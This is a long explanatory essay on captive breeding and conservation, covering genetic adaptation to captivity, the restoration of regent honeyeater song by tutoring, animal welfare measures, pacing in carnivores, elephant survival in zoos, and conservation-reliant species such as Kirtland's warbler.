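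Splitting a captive population into several small ones is a cheaper way to limit adaptation to captivity. Frankham's group kept flies for 50 generations either as one population or as several small ones with the same total effective size, such as one of 100 or four of 25. They then mixed the small populations and let them interbreed for eight to ten generations. In every comparison, the mixed flies did better in simulated wild conditions than those from the single large population, and they had more genetic diversity. Each small population had adapted less to captivity. Each had also lost different genetic variants by chance, so mixing the populations restored many of the variants that any one of them had lost.

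Keeping animals in separate groups conflicts with the usual practice of moving them between zoos so that they breed as one population. Separation would reduce transport and the spread of disease, but inbreeding would rise within each group until managers mixed the groups. The genetic advantage also depends on no group dying out, which is a poor assumption for a species with only a few dozen animals.

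Another method gives every pair the same number of surviving young, so that no family contributes more than another. Breeding by mean kinship soon has much the same effect. *Does equalization of family sizes reduce genetic adaptation to captivity?* tested the method on flies that lived for 25 generations on food containing copper sulphate. Flies from families of equal size produced 8.8% more offspring on that food than the original stock, compared with 17.5% more for flies from families of unequal size. Equalization had therefore halved adaptation, as theory predicted. But in simulated wild conditions, fitness had fallen by 38% and 43% respectively, a difference that Frankham does not consider significant. The standard defence against drift may therefore do little to keep captive animals fit for the wild.

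Zoos could also make captivity more like the wild. Larger enclosures and natural diets may help, but Frankham considers fully recreating wild conditions largely impractical, because captive breeding succeeds by keeping predators and disease away. Keepers would have to let many animals die to restore the natural selection caused by predators and harsh winters.

### Healthy, but no longer the same

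According to *Offspring survival changes over generations of captive breeding*, conservation programmes aim to halt evolution so that captive animals remain representative of their wild source. The usual measures only partly test this. A coordinator can see from the studbook that numbers are steady, young animals are surviving and the pedigree still implies 90% of the original gene diversity, but not whether the animals could feed themselves or raise young without keepers.

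Good care can hide genetic change in captive animals. Sauve and colleagues describe a population in which captivity favours genes for small bodies, but a rich diet makes every animal larger. The animals look as big as their ancestors when measured in the zoo, and the genetic difference appears only after release, when food is scarce.

Whether such a change is harmful depends partly on where the animals will live. Adaptation to captivity threatens the purpose of the programme if the species will return to the wild. But when a species has no habitat left, the same adaptation may make life in captivity easier, and resisting it keeps the animals suited to conditions they may never meet.

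*Integrating evolution in the management of captive zoo populations* equates domestication with genetic adaptation to an artificial environment under human selection. The captive rats descended in an unbroken line from wild ones, and most keepers would have welcomed their fertility, docility and care for their young. By the 25th generation, the colony was thriving but had become a different population from the one that entered the cages.

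## Learned behaviour and animal culture lost in captivity

A captive population can lose its culture, the shared behaviour animals learn from one another, even while a studbook coordinator closely manages its genes. *Animal culture* (Brakes, Aplin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a theme issue of *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* on culture and conservation. The issue gathers evidence of such social learning in fish, reptiles, birds and mammals.

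Instincts, such as many bird calls, develop without an example to copy. An animal can also learn alone through trial and error, as when a sheep wanders into good grazing and remembers the place. The behaviour becomes cultural when other sheep follow and keep using the route after the first sheep has died. Many skills combine instinct, trial and error, and copying. A young songbird is born ready to learn songs, copies an older bird, and then practises until its own song becomes stable. More than 40% of bird species learn vocalisations from their own kind, according to *Conserving avian vocal culture* (Crates, Appleby and colleagues, 2025).

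### How a tradition breaks

An animal gets its genes at conception, but it can learn a tradition only from an animal that already knows it, and only at the right age. Many songbirds copy and refine a song in their first year and hardly change it afterwards, whereas parrots can add new sounds throughout life. If one of these songbirds hears no suitable adult in its first months, it may never sing its species' song, even if it meets many good singers later.

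Traditions also shrink when there are too few tutors. Albert's lyrebird, an Australian mimic, learns its imitations mostly from neighbouring lyrebirds, and males in small patches of rainforest imitate fewer species than males in large ones. Crates and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, because a song that only a few birds know can disappear by chance. In very sparse populations, a young bird may hear no adult of its own species and copy another species instead.

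Zoos can cause the same problem by housing age groups apart. Moving young birds out of their parents' aviary can let the parents breed again sooner, but the young then learn from one another instead of from adults. Similarly, when conservationists released young California condors without adults to learn from, the birds unexpectedly took to perching on power poles, which are dangerous to them, according to Greggor, de Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies for integrating animal social learning and culture into conservation translocation practice*.

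### The regent honeyeater in the wild and in zoos

The regent honeyeater, a black and yellow songbird of south-eastern Australia, used to travel in flocks of hundreds. People cleared much of its woodland, and fewer than 250 birds probably remain in the wild, spread over about 300,000 square kilometres.

Only males sing the full song, which they use to hold a territory and attract a mate. A young male has to learn it from an adult male other than his father, because his father stops singing after his mate lays eggs and drives the young away before he starts again. Many young males now probably fail to find another male to copy.

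Crates, Langmore and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of vocal culture and fitness costs in a critically endangered songbird*, studied wild male regent honeyeaters from 2015 to 2019. They found that 27% did not sing their region's usual song. Some sang a "clipped" version of the usual Blue Mountains song, with half the syllables. Of the 146 males whose songs the team could classify, 18 (12%) sang none of their own species' songs and sounded instead like another bird, such as a little wattlebird or a pied currawong. At least four of them were more than 100 km from the nearest known male.

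In the study's statistical model, males with unusual songs had about one-tenth the odds of being paired that males with the usual song had. Once paired, they were also less likely to have a nest that reached the egg stage, but those that did raised young as successfully as the others. Five of the 18 males that sang other species' songs still paired and nested. The song may not have caused all of these differences. An isolated male has few tutors when he is young and few females to court later, so isolation could explain both his unusual song and his lack of a mate.

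Captive-bred males sang differently from all the wild birds and had the simplest songs of any group. Keepers founded the zoo population in 1995 with nestlings too young to have learned to sing, then housed each year's young males together. The captive-bred males' adult song resembles juvenile babbling. This can be explained without genetic change, whereas hatchery fish inherit their adaptations to captivity.

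The captive females had also learned a song preference. *Zoo-bred female birds prefer songs of zoo-bred males* describes an experiment in which females heard the songs of zoo-bred males, wild males and another species. They preferred the zoo-bred males' songs overall, although they were no more likely to enter the aviary where a familiar song was playing. Released birds might therefore pair with each other and ignore wild mates. Zoos released 285 birds in northern Victoria between 2001 and 2020, and most have failed to establish a breeding territory or pair with a wild bird.

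### Two wild tutors

In 2019 Taronga Zoo in Sydney recruited two wild males that sang the usual Blue Mountains song. Appleby, Langmore and colleagues (2026), in *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird*, describe how they used these birds to teach the song to captive young over three breeding seasons. Keepers moved the young males into teaching aviaries at about 30 days old and kept them there for 128 to 208 days. Some groups heard recordings of 25 wild males from sunrise to sunset, some had a live tutor, and some had both. Young females lived alongside the males.

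| Teaching | Seasons | Young males in each group | Songs matched the wild song? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020–21 | 9 | No |
| Recordings only | 2020–21 | 9 | No |
| One live tutor | 2020–21 | 13 | No |
| Recordings only | 2021–22 | 4 or 5 | No |
| One live tutor and recordings | 2021–22 and 2022–23 | 4 or 5 | Yes |
| Two live tutors | 2022–23 | 4 or 5 | Yes |

"Matched" means that statistical tests on nine song features did not distinguish the group from wild males. In the second season, all eight young males in small groups with a tutor learned the song. Four of them became tutors the following year, and with the two wild males they taught 19 more. The success rate for that third season is unclear because Appleby and colleagues say all 19 were in groups that, according to their table, contained only 14 young males.

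By the end, 32 males sang the song, or 42% of all males in the zoo population. That share has since passed half, according to Smithsonian magazine's *This Critically Endangered Bird’s Song Was About to Disappear*. Some news reports wrongly give the 42% as the share of young birds that learned the song.

Group size seems to have mattered a great deal. In the group of 13, practising juveniles overwhelmed the single tutor and often sang to each other. In small groups, the adult could control the feeders, and during encounters there the researchers saw the head-bobbing and bill-snapping that go with the song. But the large group also got its tutor late, after the oldest birds had spent two and a half months without one. The zoos could not vary group size and timing separately, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

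Nobody has yet published results showing that the tutored birds breed better after release. The researchers plan to follow them to see whether wild-born chicks pick up the song, according to The Star's *Teaching the tune of survival*. An earlier review of ten years of releases linked song tutoring to better survival, and that tutoring consisted of playing recordings to young birds, according to UNSW's *Song tutoring can help save the regent honeyeater* (2021). Since recordings alone did not teach the song in the later experiment, any survival benefit may have come from something else, such as living with other species in the aviary, which the review also favoured. Future results will also be hard to interpret, because the programme moved its releases to the Blue Mountains in 2021. If tutored birds find more mates there than earlier birds did in Victoria, the reason could be the song or the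 larger number of wild honeyeaters nearby.

### Learned migration

Keepers can teach a bird its song in an aviary, but they cannot teach an animal a migration route away from the landscape it crosses. Many hoofed mammals follow the spring growth of plants as it moves across the land, usually uphill or northwards, because young plants are the most nutritious. Biologists call this "surfing the green wave".

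The best evidence that animals learn these journeys from each other comes from a 2018 study of bighorn sheep and moose that wildlife managers had moved to new places. Jesmer, Fugate and Kauffman (2025) recount the results in *On the interface between cultural transmission, phenotypic diversity, demography and the conservation of migratory ungulates*. The animals came from migratory herds, and their new homes had green waves to follow, but at first they did not migrate. If migration were mainly instinctive, or if an animal could find the wave just by looking around, they should have set off soon after arriving.

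The new herds began to migrate only after decades. When animals were instead moved into herds that already knew the local land and had some migrating members, the newcomers began migrating within one to two years. The most plausible explanation is that each generation learned the route from others and improved it slightly by exploring. Jesmer and colleagues still call cultural migration a hypothesis that needs more testing, because few other studies have confirmed it.

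Part of a herd's knowledge of where to go may be in the land. Generations of animals wear paths into the ground, and wildebeest are thought to leave scent from glands in their hooves that others can follow. Caribou have calved in the same areas for at least 60 years, choosing places where food was reliably good over several decades, even when other places were better in a given year. A herd in a zoo has no such paths or calving grounds, so its members cannot maintain this knowledge by teaching one another.

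Whooping cranes learn their migration route by travelling with experienced birds, and Greggor and colleagues report that released cranes migrate more effectively with older ones. Where there were no experienced birds to follow, people have led the young cranes themselves. *Social learning and culture in birds* reports that people have also led northern bald ibises along an entirely new route that should suit them better as the climate changes.

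### What recordings can and cannot supply

Although the honeyeater recordings did not work as teachers, they showed that the captive birds were singing the wrong song and gave the researchers a standard for judging the pupils. They may also have added variety, since pupils that had recordings as well as live tutors heard 25 other singers, while pupils that had only live tutors sang more like their own tutor than like the average wild male. Apart from the recordings, the restored tradition descends from just two founders. Like a herd with few founders, it could easily be less varied than the population it came from.

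The recordings could not interact with the young birds. A loudspeaker cannot react to a bird's attempts at song or chase it from a feeder. Even so, wild savannah sparrows in Canada have learned songs from loudspeakers. Honeyeaters might also do better if they heard recordings earlier, but Appleby and colleagues did not test playback in the nest.

Some traditions can recover without a teacher or a recording. Captive zebra finches descended from birds raised without adult tutors returned to a wild type of song within four generations, probably because inborn preferences shift their copying towards the normal form. The zoo honeyeaters did not recover their wild song in about 25 years, perhaps because keepers separated each new group of young males from the adults, which prevented small improvements from building up. The untutored group in the experiment sang more like wild birds than earlier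 zoo birds had, possibly because its members lived closer to adults.

However, a crane cannot know from inborn preferences where to spend the winter, nor can an elephant know where to find water. This knowledge is specific to particular places, and animals may seldom need it. Greggor and colleagues note that an elephant group's knowledge of water sources may affect survival only once every few decades. A captive group could lose it without showing any sign of a problem, and its keepers may not know there was anything to record.

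Conservationists therefore have a strong reason to keep experienced adults in a breeding programme from the start. Crates and colleagues' 2025 review recommends founding captive populations with adults that already know their songs, where possible, and housing young birds within sight or at least earshot of them. This is much easier than rebuilding a tradition later. Keeping the young near adults can conflict with breeding goals, though, if separating them allows more broods.

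### Whether the restored song is the same tradition

The song in the zoos descends directly from the wild tradition. Each pupil learned it from another bird, in a chain going back to two males that learned it in the wild. If the birds had instead learned from recordings after the last singer died, the song would have survived for a time only in those recordings, and someone could reasonably call the result a revival or a copy.

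But the wild birds have also continued the tradition, in a different form. Appleby, Langmore and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency-dependence may moderate fitness costs linked to reduced bird song complexity*, followed the songs of wild males up to 2022. Among males with a known song, the share singing the usual Blue Mountains song fell from 73% in 2015 to 52% in 2019, and by 2022 nobody could find a male singing it. The share singing the clipped song rose from 5% in 2015 to 91% in 2022. The clipped song may have begun as one bird's copying error that others learned because they had no better tutor. If a tradition remains the same as long as its transmission is unbroken, the clipped song continues the original tradition as much as the song in the zoos does.

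The song that the zoos saved is not especially old. Crates and colleagues' 2021 study found that in recordings from 1986 to 2011, most Blue Mountains males sang a song closer to the one now typical of the Northern Tablelands, farther north. Keepers restored the song that was most common from 2015 to 2019, partly because the two available tutors sang it.

Teaching zoo-bred males the longer song carries a risk, because wild females might now find it strange. As the clipped song spread, males that sang it became more likely to find a mate, which suggests that females may come to accept whatever song is common. Appleby and colleagues still argue for teaching the longer song, because zoos would need years to adjust to every change in the wild, and further simplification could make a small population even less able to breed. Some evidence supports the second concern. Paired males that sang the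 clipped song in 2020–22 were less likely to nest than paired males that sang the longer song in 2015–19. But the population was also sparser in the later period, so the song may not be the cause.

Brakes and colleagues suggest protecting a population's "cultural capacity" instead, meaning the conditions in which animals can invent behaviour and learn it from each other. For honeyeaters, this means having enough adult males, close enough together, for a young male to find one in his first months. Any particular song could then change without the tradition ending. Brakes and colleagues also suggest that a culture may have value for the animals themselves, apart from its usefulness to conservation, though they admit this is hard to assess.

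On this view, the zoos have restored a song and a way of passing it on, but the tradition still depends on keepers, who decide which birds teach and how many pupils each has. That would change if wild-born males began learning the song from released birds and passing it on.

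## Welfare in captivity and how it is measured

A captive animal can lose its group's traditions and still be healthy and content. Judging an animal's welfare is harder than it looks, as a dispute over three elephants at Johannesburg Zoo shows. The World's *Lawsuit hopes to get three African elephants out of Johannesburg Zoo* (2026) reports that visitors thought Lammie, Mopane and Ramadiba were happy, and that the zoo's spokesperson called them "well taken care of". Elephant specialists supporting a lawsuit for the elephants' release called them depressed and stressed. The court papers describe a fairly barren enclosure not much larger than a soccer field, where Ramadiba had banged his head against poles. The Pretoria High Court had not decided the case when The Citizen's *Wild animals belong in the wild, not cages* (2026) appeared in August.

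### Three ideas of welfare

The two sides may partly be talking about different things. Animal welfare scientists work with three main ideas of welfare.

- Health and function: an animal fares well if its body works as it should, so that it grows, resists disease, breeds and lives long.
- Feelings: an animal fares well if its experiences are mostly pleasant, with more comfort and play than pain, fear and boredom.
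- Natural living: an animal fares well if it can live according to its nature. For an elephant, this includes walking long distances, foraging for much of the day and living in a family.

These ideas often lead to the same conclusion. A broken leg impairs an animal's body, hurts, and stops it from walking. But an antelope running from a lion is terrified even though it is behaving naturally, and an overfed ape may enjoy the meals that damage its heart.

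Each idea also needs its own evidence. Vets' records cover much of health and function, while assessing natural living requires comparing the animal with wild members of its species. Nobody can observe an animal's feelings directly, so researchers infer them from its behaviour, its body and its surroundings.

### The Five Domains model

The Five Domains model is a widely used way of making that inference. Four domains cover the animal's body and circumstances, and the fifth covers the feelings these probably produce. According to *Introducing the Mellorater*, a paper about an app for recording such assessments, the model dates from 1994. Its designers wanted to judge how much an experiment would harm a laboratory animal, and others later adapted it for farm animals, pets and zoo animals. *The 2020 Five Domains Model* (Mellor, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2020) added the animal's interactions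 with people.

| Domain | What a keeper might record | Feelings it may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | Weight, body condition, water, diet | Hunger, thirst, enjoyment of food |
| Physical environment | Space, temperature, air quality, bedding | Discomfort or ease |
| Health | Injury, lameness, disease, fitness | Pain, weakness, vigour |
| Behavioural interactions | Foraging, play, pacing, contact with other animals and people | Fear, boredom, interest, companionship |
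| Mental state | A judgement based on the other four | The overall balance |

Assessors measure what they can in the first four domains before they cautiously infer feelings, as *A Ten-Stage Protocol for Assessing the Welfare of Individual Non-Captive Wild Animals* explains for free-roaming horses. They need some knowledge of the species to make these measurements. *Welfare Implications for Tigers in Travelling Circuses* notes that wild Bengal tigers eat several kinds of deer, while captive ones usually get beef, chicken, horse or rabbit. A keeper who recorded only how much meat a tiger ate could miss that its diet lacked the bones that help keep its teeth healthy.

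Zoos can also pool their behaviour records. *ZooMonitor Community* describes a system that lets researchers compare animals across many zoos, with giraffes as the first completed case. Earlier studies had found that zoo giraffes spent less time feeding than wild ones, and that this might be connected with abnormal mouth movements.

In the Five Domains model, an animal's welfare depends only on its feelings, a position that *Rethinking the utility of the Five Domains model* identifies with philosophical hedonism. Under this model, never having hunted lowers a zoo lion's welfare only if the lion feels frustrated or misses out on a pleasure. The model therefore cannot be used to determine whether confinement wrongs a contented animal, which is a question for the capabilities approach.

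### Stereotypy and its causes

A common warning sign in captive animals is stereotypy, which is repetitive, unvarying behaviour with no apparent goal. A bear may pace the same path for hours, and an elephant may sway from side to side. Researchers have proposed several causes, which can act together.

One possible cause of abnormal behaviour in captive animals is frustrated motivation, when an animal has a strong urge to do something that its enclosure prevents. Captive carnivores often pace most just before they are fed, which led many researchers to suspect that they wanted to hunt. Another possible cause is early deprivation, especially separation from the mother. *Reviving the Dire Wolf?* reports that hand-reared animals usually show more abnormal behaviour, but sometimes show less.

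Captivity may also alter how the brain develops. Kroshko, Clubb and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypic route-tracing in captive Carnivora is predicted by species-typical home range sizes*, note that animals raised in captivity often have smaller brains, learn less well and are more likely to persist with a response than wild-caught ones. They proposed a test to separate this explanation from frustration. If carnivores pace because they miss ranging widely, the effect should be strongest in animals caught as adults, which have ranged widely before. It should be strongest in captive-raised animals if captivity has impaired their brains. The researchers abandoned the test because they could find the birthplaces of only about 15% of their subjects.

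The absence of stereotypy does not prove good welfare. An animal may lie still all day because it is ill, afraid or apathetic, or because its enclosure offers nothing to do. Repetitive movement may help some animals cope, so an animal that paces could be less distressed than one that lies still. Stereotypy is also hard to eliminate once it has developed and can outlast its cause, so a bear that paces in a good enclosure may have started doing so in a previous, poorer one.

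### Why some carnivores pace

Species differ greatly in how they respond to captivity. In *Captivity effects on wide-ranging carnivores*, Clubb and Mason (2003) tried to explain why by comparing published records of pacing and infant deaths in 33 carnivore species with how each species lives in the wild. Species that travel far in the wild paced more and lost more of their young in captivity, while no aspect of natural foraging predicted either problem.

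Polar bears did worst. According to the Associated Press (2003), they spent 25% of their time pacing, 65% of their infants died, and their enclosures were about a millionth the size of their usual range. Science News' *Carnivores in Captivity* adds that infant deaths in captivity did not track infant deaths in the wild, so the natural fragility of some species' young does not explain the pattern. Clubb and Mason concluded that zoos should either fundamentally improve how they keep wide-ranging carnivores or phase them out.

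With more data and stricter rules for including a species, Kroshko and colleagues later confirmed the link between range size and pacing across 23 species, but could not reproduce the link with infant deaths. They also found that species that chase their prey over long distances paced more, which gave some support to the hunting explanation.

Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues (2023), in *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles*, asked which aspect of a large range matters for welfare in captivity. They assembled data on 456 pacing animals from 27 species, and on 13,518 zoo births from 42 species between 2010 and 2019. Range size explained only 18% of the variation between species in pacing, and none of the variation in deaths before age one.

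A better predictor was how often a species moves from one part of its range to another. This was estimated as the ratio of the distance an animal travels in a day to the distance around its yearly range, treated as a circle. A red fox has a ratio of 1.17, so in a day it travels farther than the distance around its range and soon knows the whole area. A giant panda has a modest range but a ratio of only 0.04, because it stays in one small area for a while and then moves to another.

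Animals with low ratios paced more, and more of their young died. The ratio explained 63% of the variation in pacing. Without polar bears, which had an unusually strong influence on the result, it explained 44% of the variation in pacing and about 16% of the variation in young animals' deaths. Hunting and diet did not explain the effect of range size. Bandeli and colleagues suggest that a pacing bear may be trying to go somewhere else, which would support the frustration theory.

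The ratio could be calculated for only 19 of the species with pacing data. A comparison between species also cannot prove what an individual bear wants. Researchers tend to study animals that pace, so the pacing figures cover only those animals and do not show how common pacing is.

### Zoo elephants, wild elephants and timber elephants

Lifespan is easier to measure than frustration, but the results depend heavily on the comparison group. *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2008) compared 786 females recorded in European zoos from 1960 to 2005 with 1,089 African elephants in Kenya's Amboseli National Park and 2,905 Asian elephants working in the Burmese timber industry.

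| Females | Median lifespan if born in a zoo | Median lifespan in the comparison population |
|---|---|---|
| African elephants | 16.9 years | 56.0 years in Amboseli, or 35.9 including deaths caused by people |
| Asian elephants | 18.9 years | 41.7 years for captive-born timber elephants |

The median lifespan of African zoo elephants is uncertain because the data give no upper limit for it. Death rates among adults are firmer evidence. In 2005, an adult African female in a zoo was still 2.8 times as likely to die as one in Amboseli facing only natural causes of death.

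Some of the harm to Asian elephants seemed to begin very early. A first pregnancy in a zoo had a 42% chance of producing a calf that lived to age one, compared with 83% in the timber camps. Among females that reached adulthood, those born in zoos also died younger than those imported from the wild, which had usually arrived at about age three. Clubb and colleagues inferred that something during pregnancy or early infancy had lasting effects, and suspected stress, obesity or both.

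Critics questioned the comparison with Amboseli. According to Scientific American, the zoo biologist Robert Wiese pointed out that 142 of the Amboseli elephants had died from spearing, gunshots or other mishaps. He also argued that survival is not the only measure of welfare. The timber camps are not an ideal standard either. *Taming age mortality in semi-captive Asian elephants* found that deaths among calves in the camps rose by more than half between the ages of three and four, when people tame them. The timber elephants outlived those in zoos despite this, which makes the zoo results look worse.

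Newer data are more favourable to zoos. *The historical development of zoo elephant survivorship* found that adult survival in North American and European zoos had improved since 1910 in both species, and was now better than in some populations outside zoos and worse than in others. In July 2026, Fiona Sach of the Zoological Society of London (ZSL) and colleagues published an analysis of more than 3,000 zoo elephants. According to ZSL (2026), life expectancy was up to 21% higher for females and 44% higher for males in 1992–2024 than in 1960–1992, and survival now matched or exceeded that of the Burmese timber elephants and of wild elephants in Amboseli and Samburu in Kenya.

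Zoos and the organisation that manages their records took part in that study, while its sharpest critic, Chris Lewis, works for Born Free, which campaigns to end elephant keeping in British zoos. In *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?*, Lewis objects that the study included human-caused deaths in its wild populations. He also notes that infant survival was still lower in zoos than in the comparison populations for African females and for Asian elephants of both sexes. He is less fair when he compares average lifespans in zoos with the greatest ages reached in the wild, since few wild elephants live that long.

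Someone deciding where an elephant would live longest should count wild elephants killed by people, because spears and guns are real dangers. But a zoo could protect elephants from poachers and still make them ill, so someone asking whether zoo life damages an elephant's health should leave those deaths out.

### Which mammals gain years in a zoo

The poor results for elephants seem to conflict with the general pattern. *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits* (Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo and wild populations of 59 mammal species and found that 84% lived longer in zoos, including every carnivore in the study. It measured longevity as the age by which 90% of animals that survived their first year had died.

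Both findings can be explained by how much danger zoos remove. Zoos protect animals from predators, hunger, fights and disease. Small, fast-breeding mammals face a high risk of dying from these each year in the wild, so they gain a great deal. Adult elephants have few natural enemies and a low yearly risk of dying, so even modest harm from stress or obesity can outweigh the benefit of protection. Tidière and colleagues plotted elephants beside their own data for comparison but left them out of the analysis because the elephant records did not meet their criteria. Among the species they did analyse, the slow-living ones gained least.

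The study is limited as a measure of welfare today because it leaves out deaths in the first year, which are a major problem for some captive species. It also could include animals born in a given period only after nearly all of them had died, so its results for long-lived species mostly reflect how zoos kept them decades ago.

### Enrichment, or keeping different animals

Zoos try to reduce stereotypy through enrichment, which means changing an enclosure or routine to give animals more to do. Keepers may hide food or put it in a puzzle that takes time to open. According to Bandeli and colleagues, analyses of many trials found that food-based enrichment reduces carnivores' pacing by about half on average. This is a substantial benefit, but the polar bears that paced in Bandeli and colleagues' data did so for a median of 52% of the time, so a typical one would still pace for about a quarter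 of the time after an average improvement.

Bandeli and colleagues think that food puzzles, running wheels and extra space don't address the main problem for animals that naturally move from place to place. They suggest giving these animals a choice of connected enclosures, unfamiliar surroundings and harder problems to solve. Some zoos already do this, but nobody has established which approach works best. Drugs such as fluoxetine (Prozac) can also reduce pacing, but the animal's enclosure may still be unsuitable.

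The alternative is to stop keeping the species that do worst. In Deseret News' *Zoo life especially hard on animals that roam widely* (2003), Georgia Mason advised zoos to replace wide-ranging animals, as they died, with animals that range less. Bandeli and colleagues add the conservation argument that zoos spread their resources over some 4,000 species, and 115 of the 173 carnivores in their shared records number fewer than 100 animals. Giving up some species would leave room for larger populations of others, but the species given up would no longer have a captive population as insurance against extinction.

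The Detroit Zoo sent its last two elephants to a sanctuary in 2005 because it believed it could not meet their needs. Campaigners elsewhere want other zoos to do the same. The Korea Times' *Poor living conditions, stress plague elephants in Korean zoos* (2026) reports on a survey by the group Animal Liberation Wave, which visited eight facilities. Outdoor space ranged from 100 to 4,980 square metres per elephant, so at least one facility fell short of the legal minimum of 125, and a national average could obscure large differences between facilities. Among the ten elephants whose cause of death was known, too few for a reliable estimate of lifespan, the average age at death was 32.1, and only one had died of old age.

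### What "well cared for" can mean

Safety, long life, good health, good feelings and natural behaviour do not always occur together, and polar bears are the clearest example. *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions* found that females of four marine mammal species, including polar bears, now have life expectancies in zoos 1.65 to 3.55 times as long as in the wild. Yet some zoo polar bears pace for half the day, and about 52% of cubs born in zoos die within a year, compared with an estimated 45% in the wild.

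Animals can live longer in zoos without being healthier. *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins* compared 305 zoo penguins with 1,895 wild ones. Half of the zoo birds lived to almost 21, compared with 13.5 years in the wild, apparently because zoo life protected them from sudden death. But chemical marks on their DNA suggested that their bodies were ageing faster than those of wild birds. Great apes also tend to live longer in zoos, but many are overweight, and *Global Data From Great Ape Zoo Populations* argues that zoos should now aim to extend the apes' healthy years, not just their lifespans.

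Natural behaviour is not a reliable measure of how good an animal feels, since fear and hunger are natural too. It still matters to conservation, because animals released into the wild need it. *Advancing evidence-informed practice in modern zoos* examined 103 European breeding programmes and found that 75% were meant as insurance against extinction, but only 28% listed release or population restoration as a direct role. A zoo might have good reason to let an animal learn to fear predators if it may be released, even though the lessons would be unpleasant, but they would be much harder to justify for an animal that will never leave.

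A claim that an animal is well cared for therefore needs to specify the measure used and what the animal is being compared with. Even if both sides in the Johannesburg dispute did this, they would still have a factual question to settle, because the court papers also describe Lammie as in "poor physical condition", which a vet could check. But elephants with good food and medical care could still be depressed, as the specialists claim these are, and even if they felt content, they might not be living as elephants do.

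## Permanent dependence on a custodian

Somebody has to feed the three elephants in Johannesburg Zoo every day as long as they stay there. Many wild animals also depend on people, although they find their own food and choose their own mates. Biologists call a species conservation-reliant if, even after its numbers have recovered, it would decline again once management stopped.

Scott, Goble and colleagues proposed the term "conservation-reliant" in *Recovery of imperiled species under the Endangered Species Act* (2005) because so few species were leaving the US endangered list. Under the Act, the government lists a species, deals with the threats to it, and then removes it from the list. By 2005, only 13 of 1,260 listed species had recovered enough to be removed. Some of these had a simple problem, such as the Aleutian Canada goose, which recovered once the foxes that people had brought to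 its nesting islands were gone. But most listed species face threats that keep coming back, such as invasive predators or the loss of natural fires.

Scott and colleagues defined a conservation-reliant species as one that can sustain itself in the wild only if people continue management that has been proven to work. The threats must be treatable, and governments must be able to keep treating them for as long as necessary. Scott and colleagues avoided the phrase "in perpetuity", which they called "a lightning rod".

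In 2010 Scott and another group of colleagues estimated that 84% of listed species were conservation-reliant. Goble, Wiens and colleagues specify in *Conservation-Reliant Species* (2012) that the figure covers species with recovery plans. A species counted as conservation-reliant if it would need any of five kinds of continuing action: controlling other species, controlling pollution, managing habitat, limiting hunting or human access, or adding animals to the population.

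Carroll, Rohlf and colleagues (2015), in *Connectivity Conservation and Endangered Species Recovery*, consider the definition behind the 84% figure too broad. Almost every species needs laws against destroying its habitat, and a pesticide ban is not care in the way that regular releases of new animals are. They would count only species that cannot persist in the wild unless people keep intervening directly. That would exclude grey wolves, which would thrive if humans vanished, but include black-footed ferrets, because plague would still be killing them. The 84% figure is therefore better evidence that threats persist than that most listed species need constant care.

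### Degrees of dependence

Scott and colleagues' 2005 paper arranges species by how much help they need. The table gives a simplified version.

| What people have to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Enforce ordinary wildlife law | Brown pelican |
| Renew the habitat from time to time | Kirtland's warbler |
| Hold off one threat continuously | Robbins' cinquefoil, a plant that needs a fence and staff to prevent trampling |
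| Keep a whole landscape working | Salmon in large dammed rivers |
| Keep releasing captive-bred animals | California condor |
| Provide everything | Guam kingfisher (sihek), which then lived only in captivity |

The 2005 definition excludes the last two rows. Scott and colleagues argued that calling such populations recovered would defeat the Act's aim of conserving ecosystems. The 2010 count seems to have used a looser definition, since one of its five actions was adding animals to a population.

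A population can still be self-sustaining if people occasionally move a few animals into it. In January 2026, biologists moved 48 Florida scrub-jays from three populations to a state park near Bradenton, according to WLRN's *Moving a threatened species across Florida may be key to its survival* (2026). The birds should bring new genetic variation, and the biologists hope they will establish territories and breed without further help.

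### Kirtland's warbler after delisting

Kirtland's warbler is a small songbird that nests on the ground, almost entirely in northern Michigan, among jack pines about 5 to 23 years old. These young trees used to grow up after fires. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Removing the Kirtland's Warbler* (2019) reports that the region's jack pine forests used to burn about every 60 years, but fire suppression has lengthened the interval to about 775 years. The number of singing males, which biologists use to estimate the number of pairs, fell to 167 in 1974 and again in 1987.

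State and federal agencies now use logging instead of fire to maintain habitat for Kirtland's warbler. They cut mature pines, sell the timber and plant dense new stands on a managed area of about 88,800 hectares. The timber income allows replanting that conservation budgets could not cover, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2019). The warbler passed its recovery goal of 1,000 pairs in 2001 and came off the federal list in November 2019. All About Birds' *Kirtland's Warbler Delisted After 47 Years of Conservation Work* reports that, as a condition of delisting, the agencies signed an agreement to continue the habitat work. Michigan's share included planting 1.8 million seedlings a year.

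Cowbird trapping, another part of the work, turned out to be less permanent. Brown-headed cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and by 1971 they were using 69% of warbler nests, according to USGS's *Terrestrial Native Species and Habitat Restoration*. Trapping began in 1972 and soon cut this to about 6%. In 2018 researchers closed every trap on the Michigan breeding grounds to test whether the warblers still needed the protection. They found cowbird eggs in only 4 of 514 nests, so managers could suspend trapping. But nobody knows why cowbirds had become scarce, so someone has to keep watching for their return.

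Audubon puts the continuing cost of management, monitoring and outreach at about $376,000 a year, plus $2 million for research and other short-term projects. KAXE (2019) estimates $2 million a year. Supporters hoped to raise an endowment of about $7.5 million, whose income would pay for the work. All About Birds' *View from Sapsucker Woods* presents this as a one-time solution that would cover the most important work forever. The endowment would have to earn about 5% a year to cover even the lower annual estimate, and more to keep up with inflation.

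In 2017 a population model predicted that the Kirtland's warbler population would remain stable for 50 years under current management, according to Defenders of Wildlife. But the Kirtland's Warbler Conservation Team (2025) counted 1,522 singing males in 2025, down 32% from 2,245 in 2021. The management itself largely caused the decline. Planting had expanded in the late 1980s, so most of the managed stands are now 30 to 40 years old, which is too old for warblers. Trees planted that densely take at least 60 years to reach marketable size, so managers could not yet sell them and had fewer chances to clear land for new pines.

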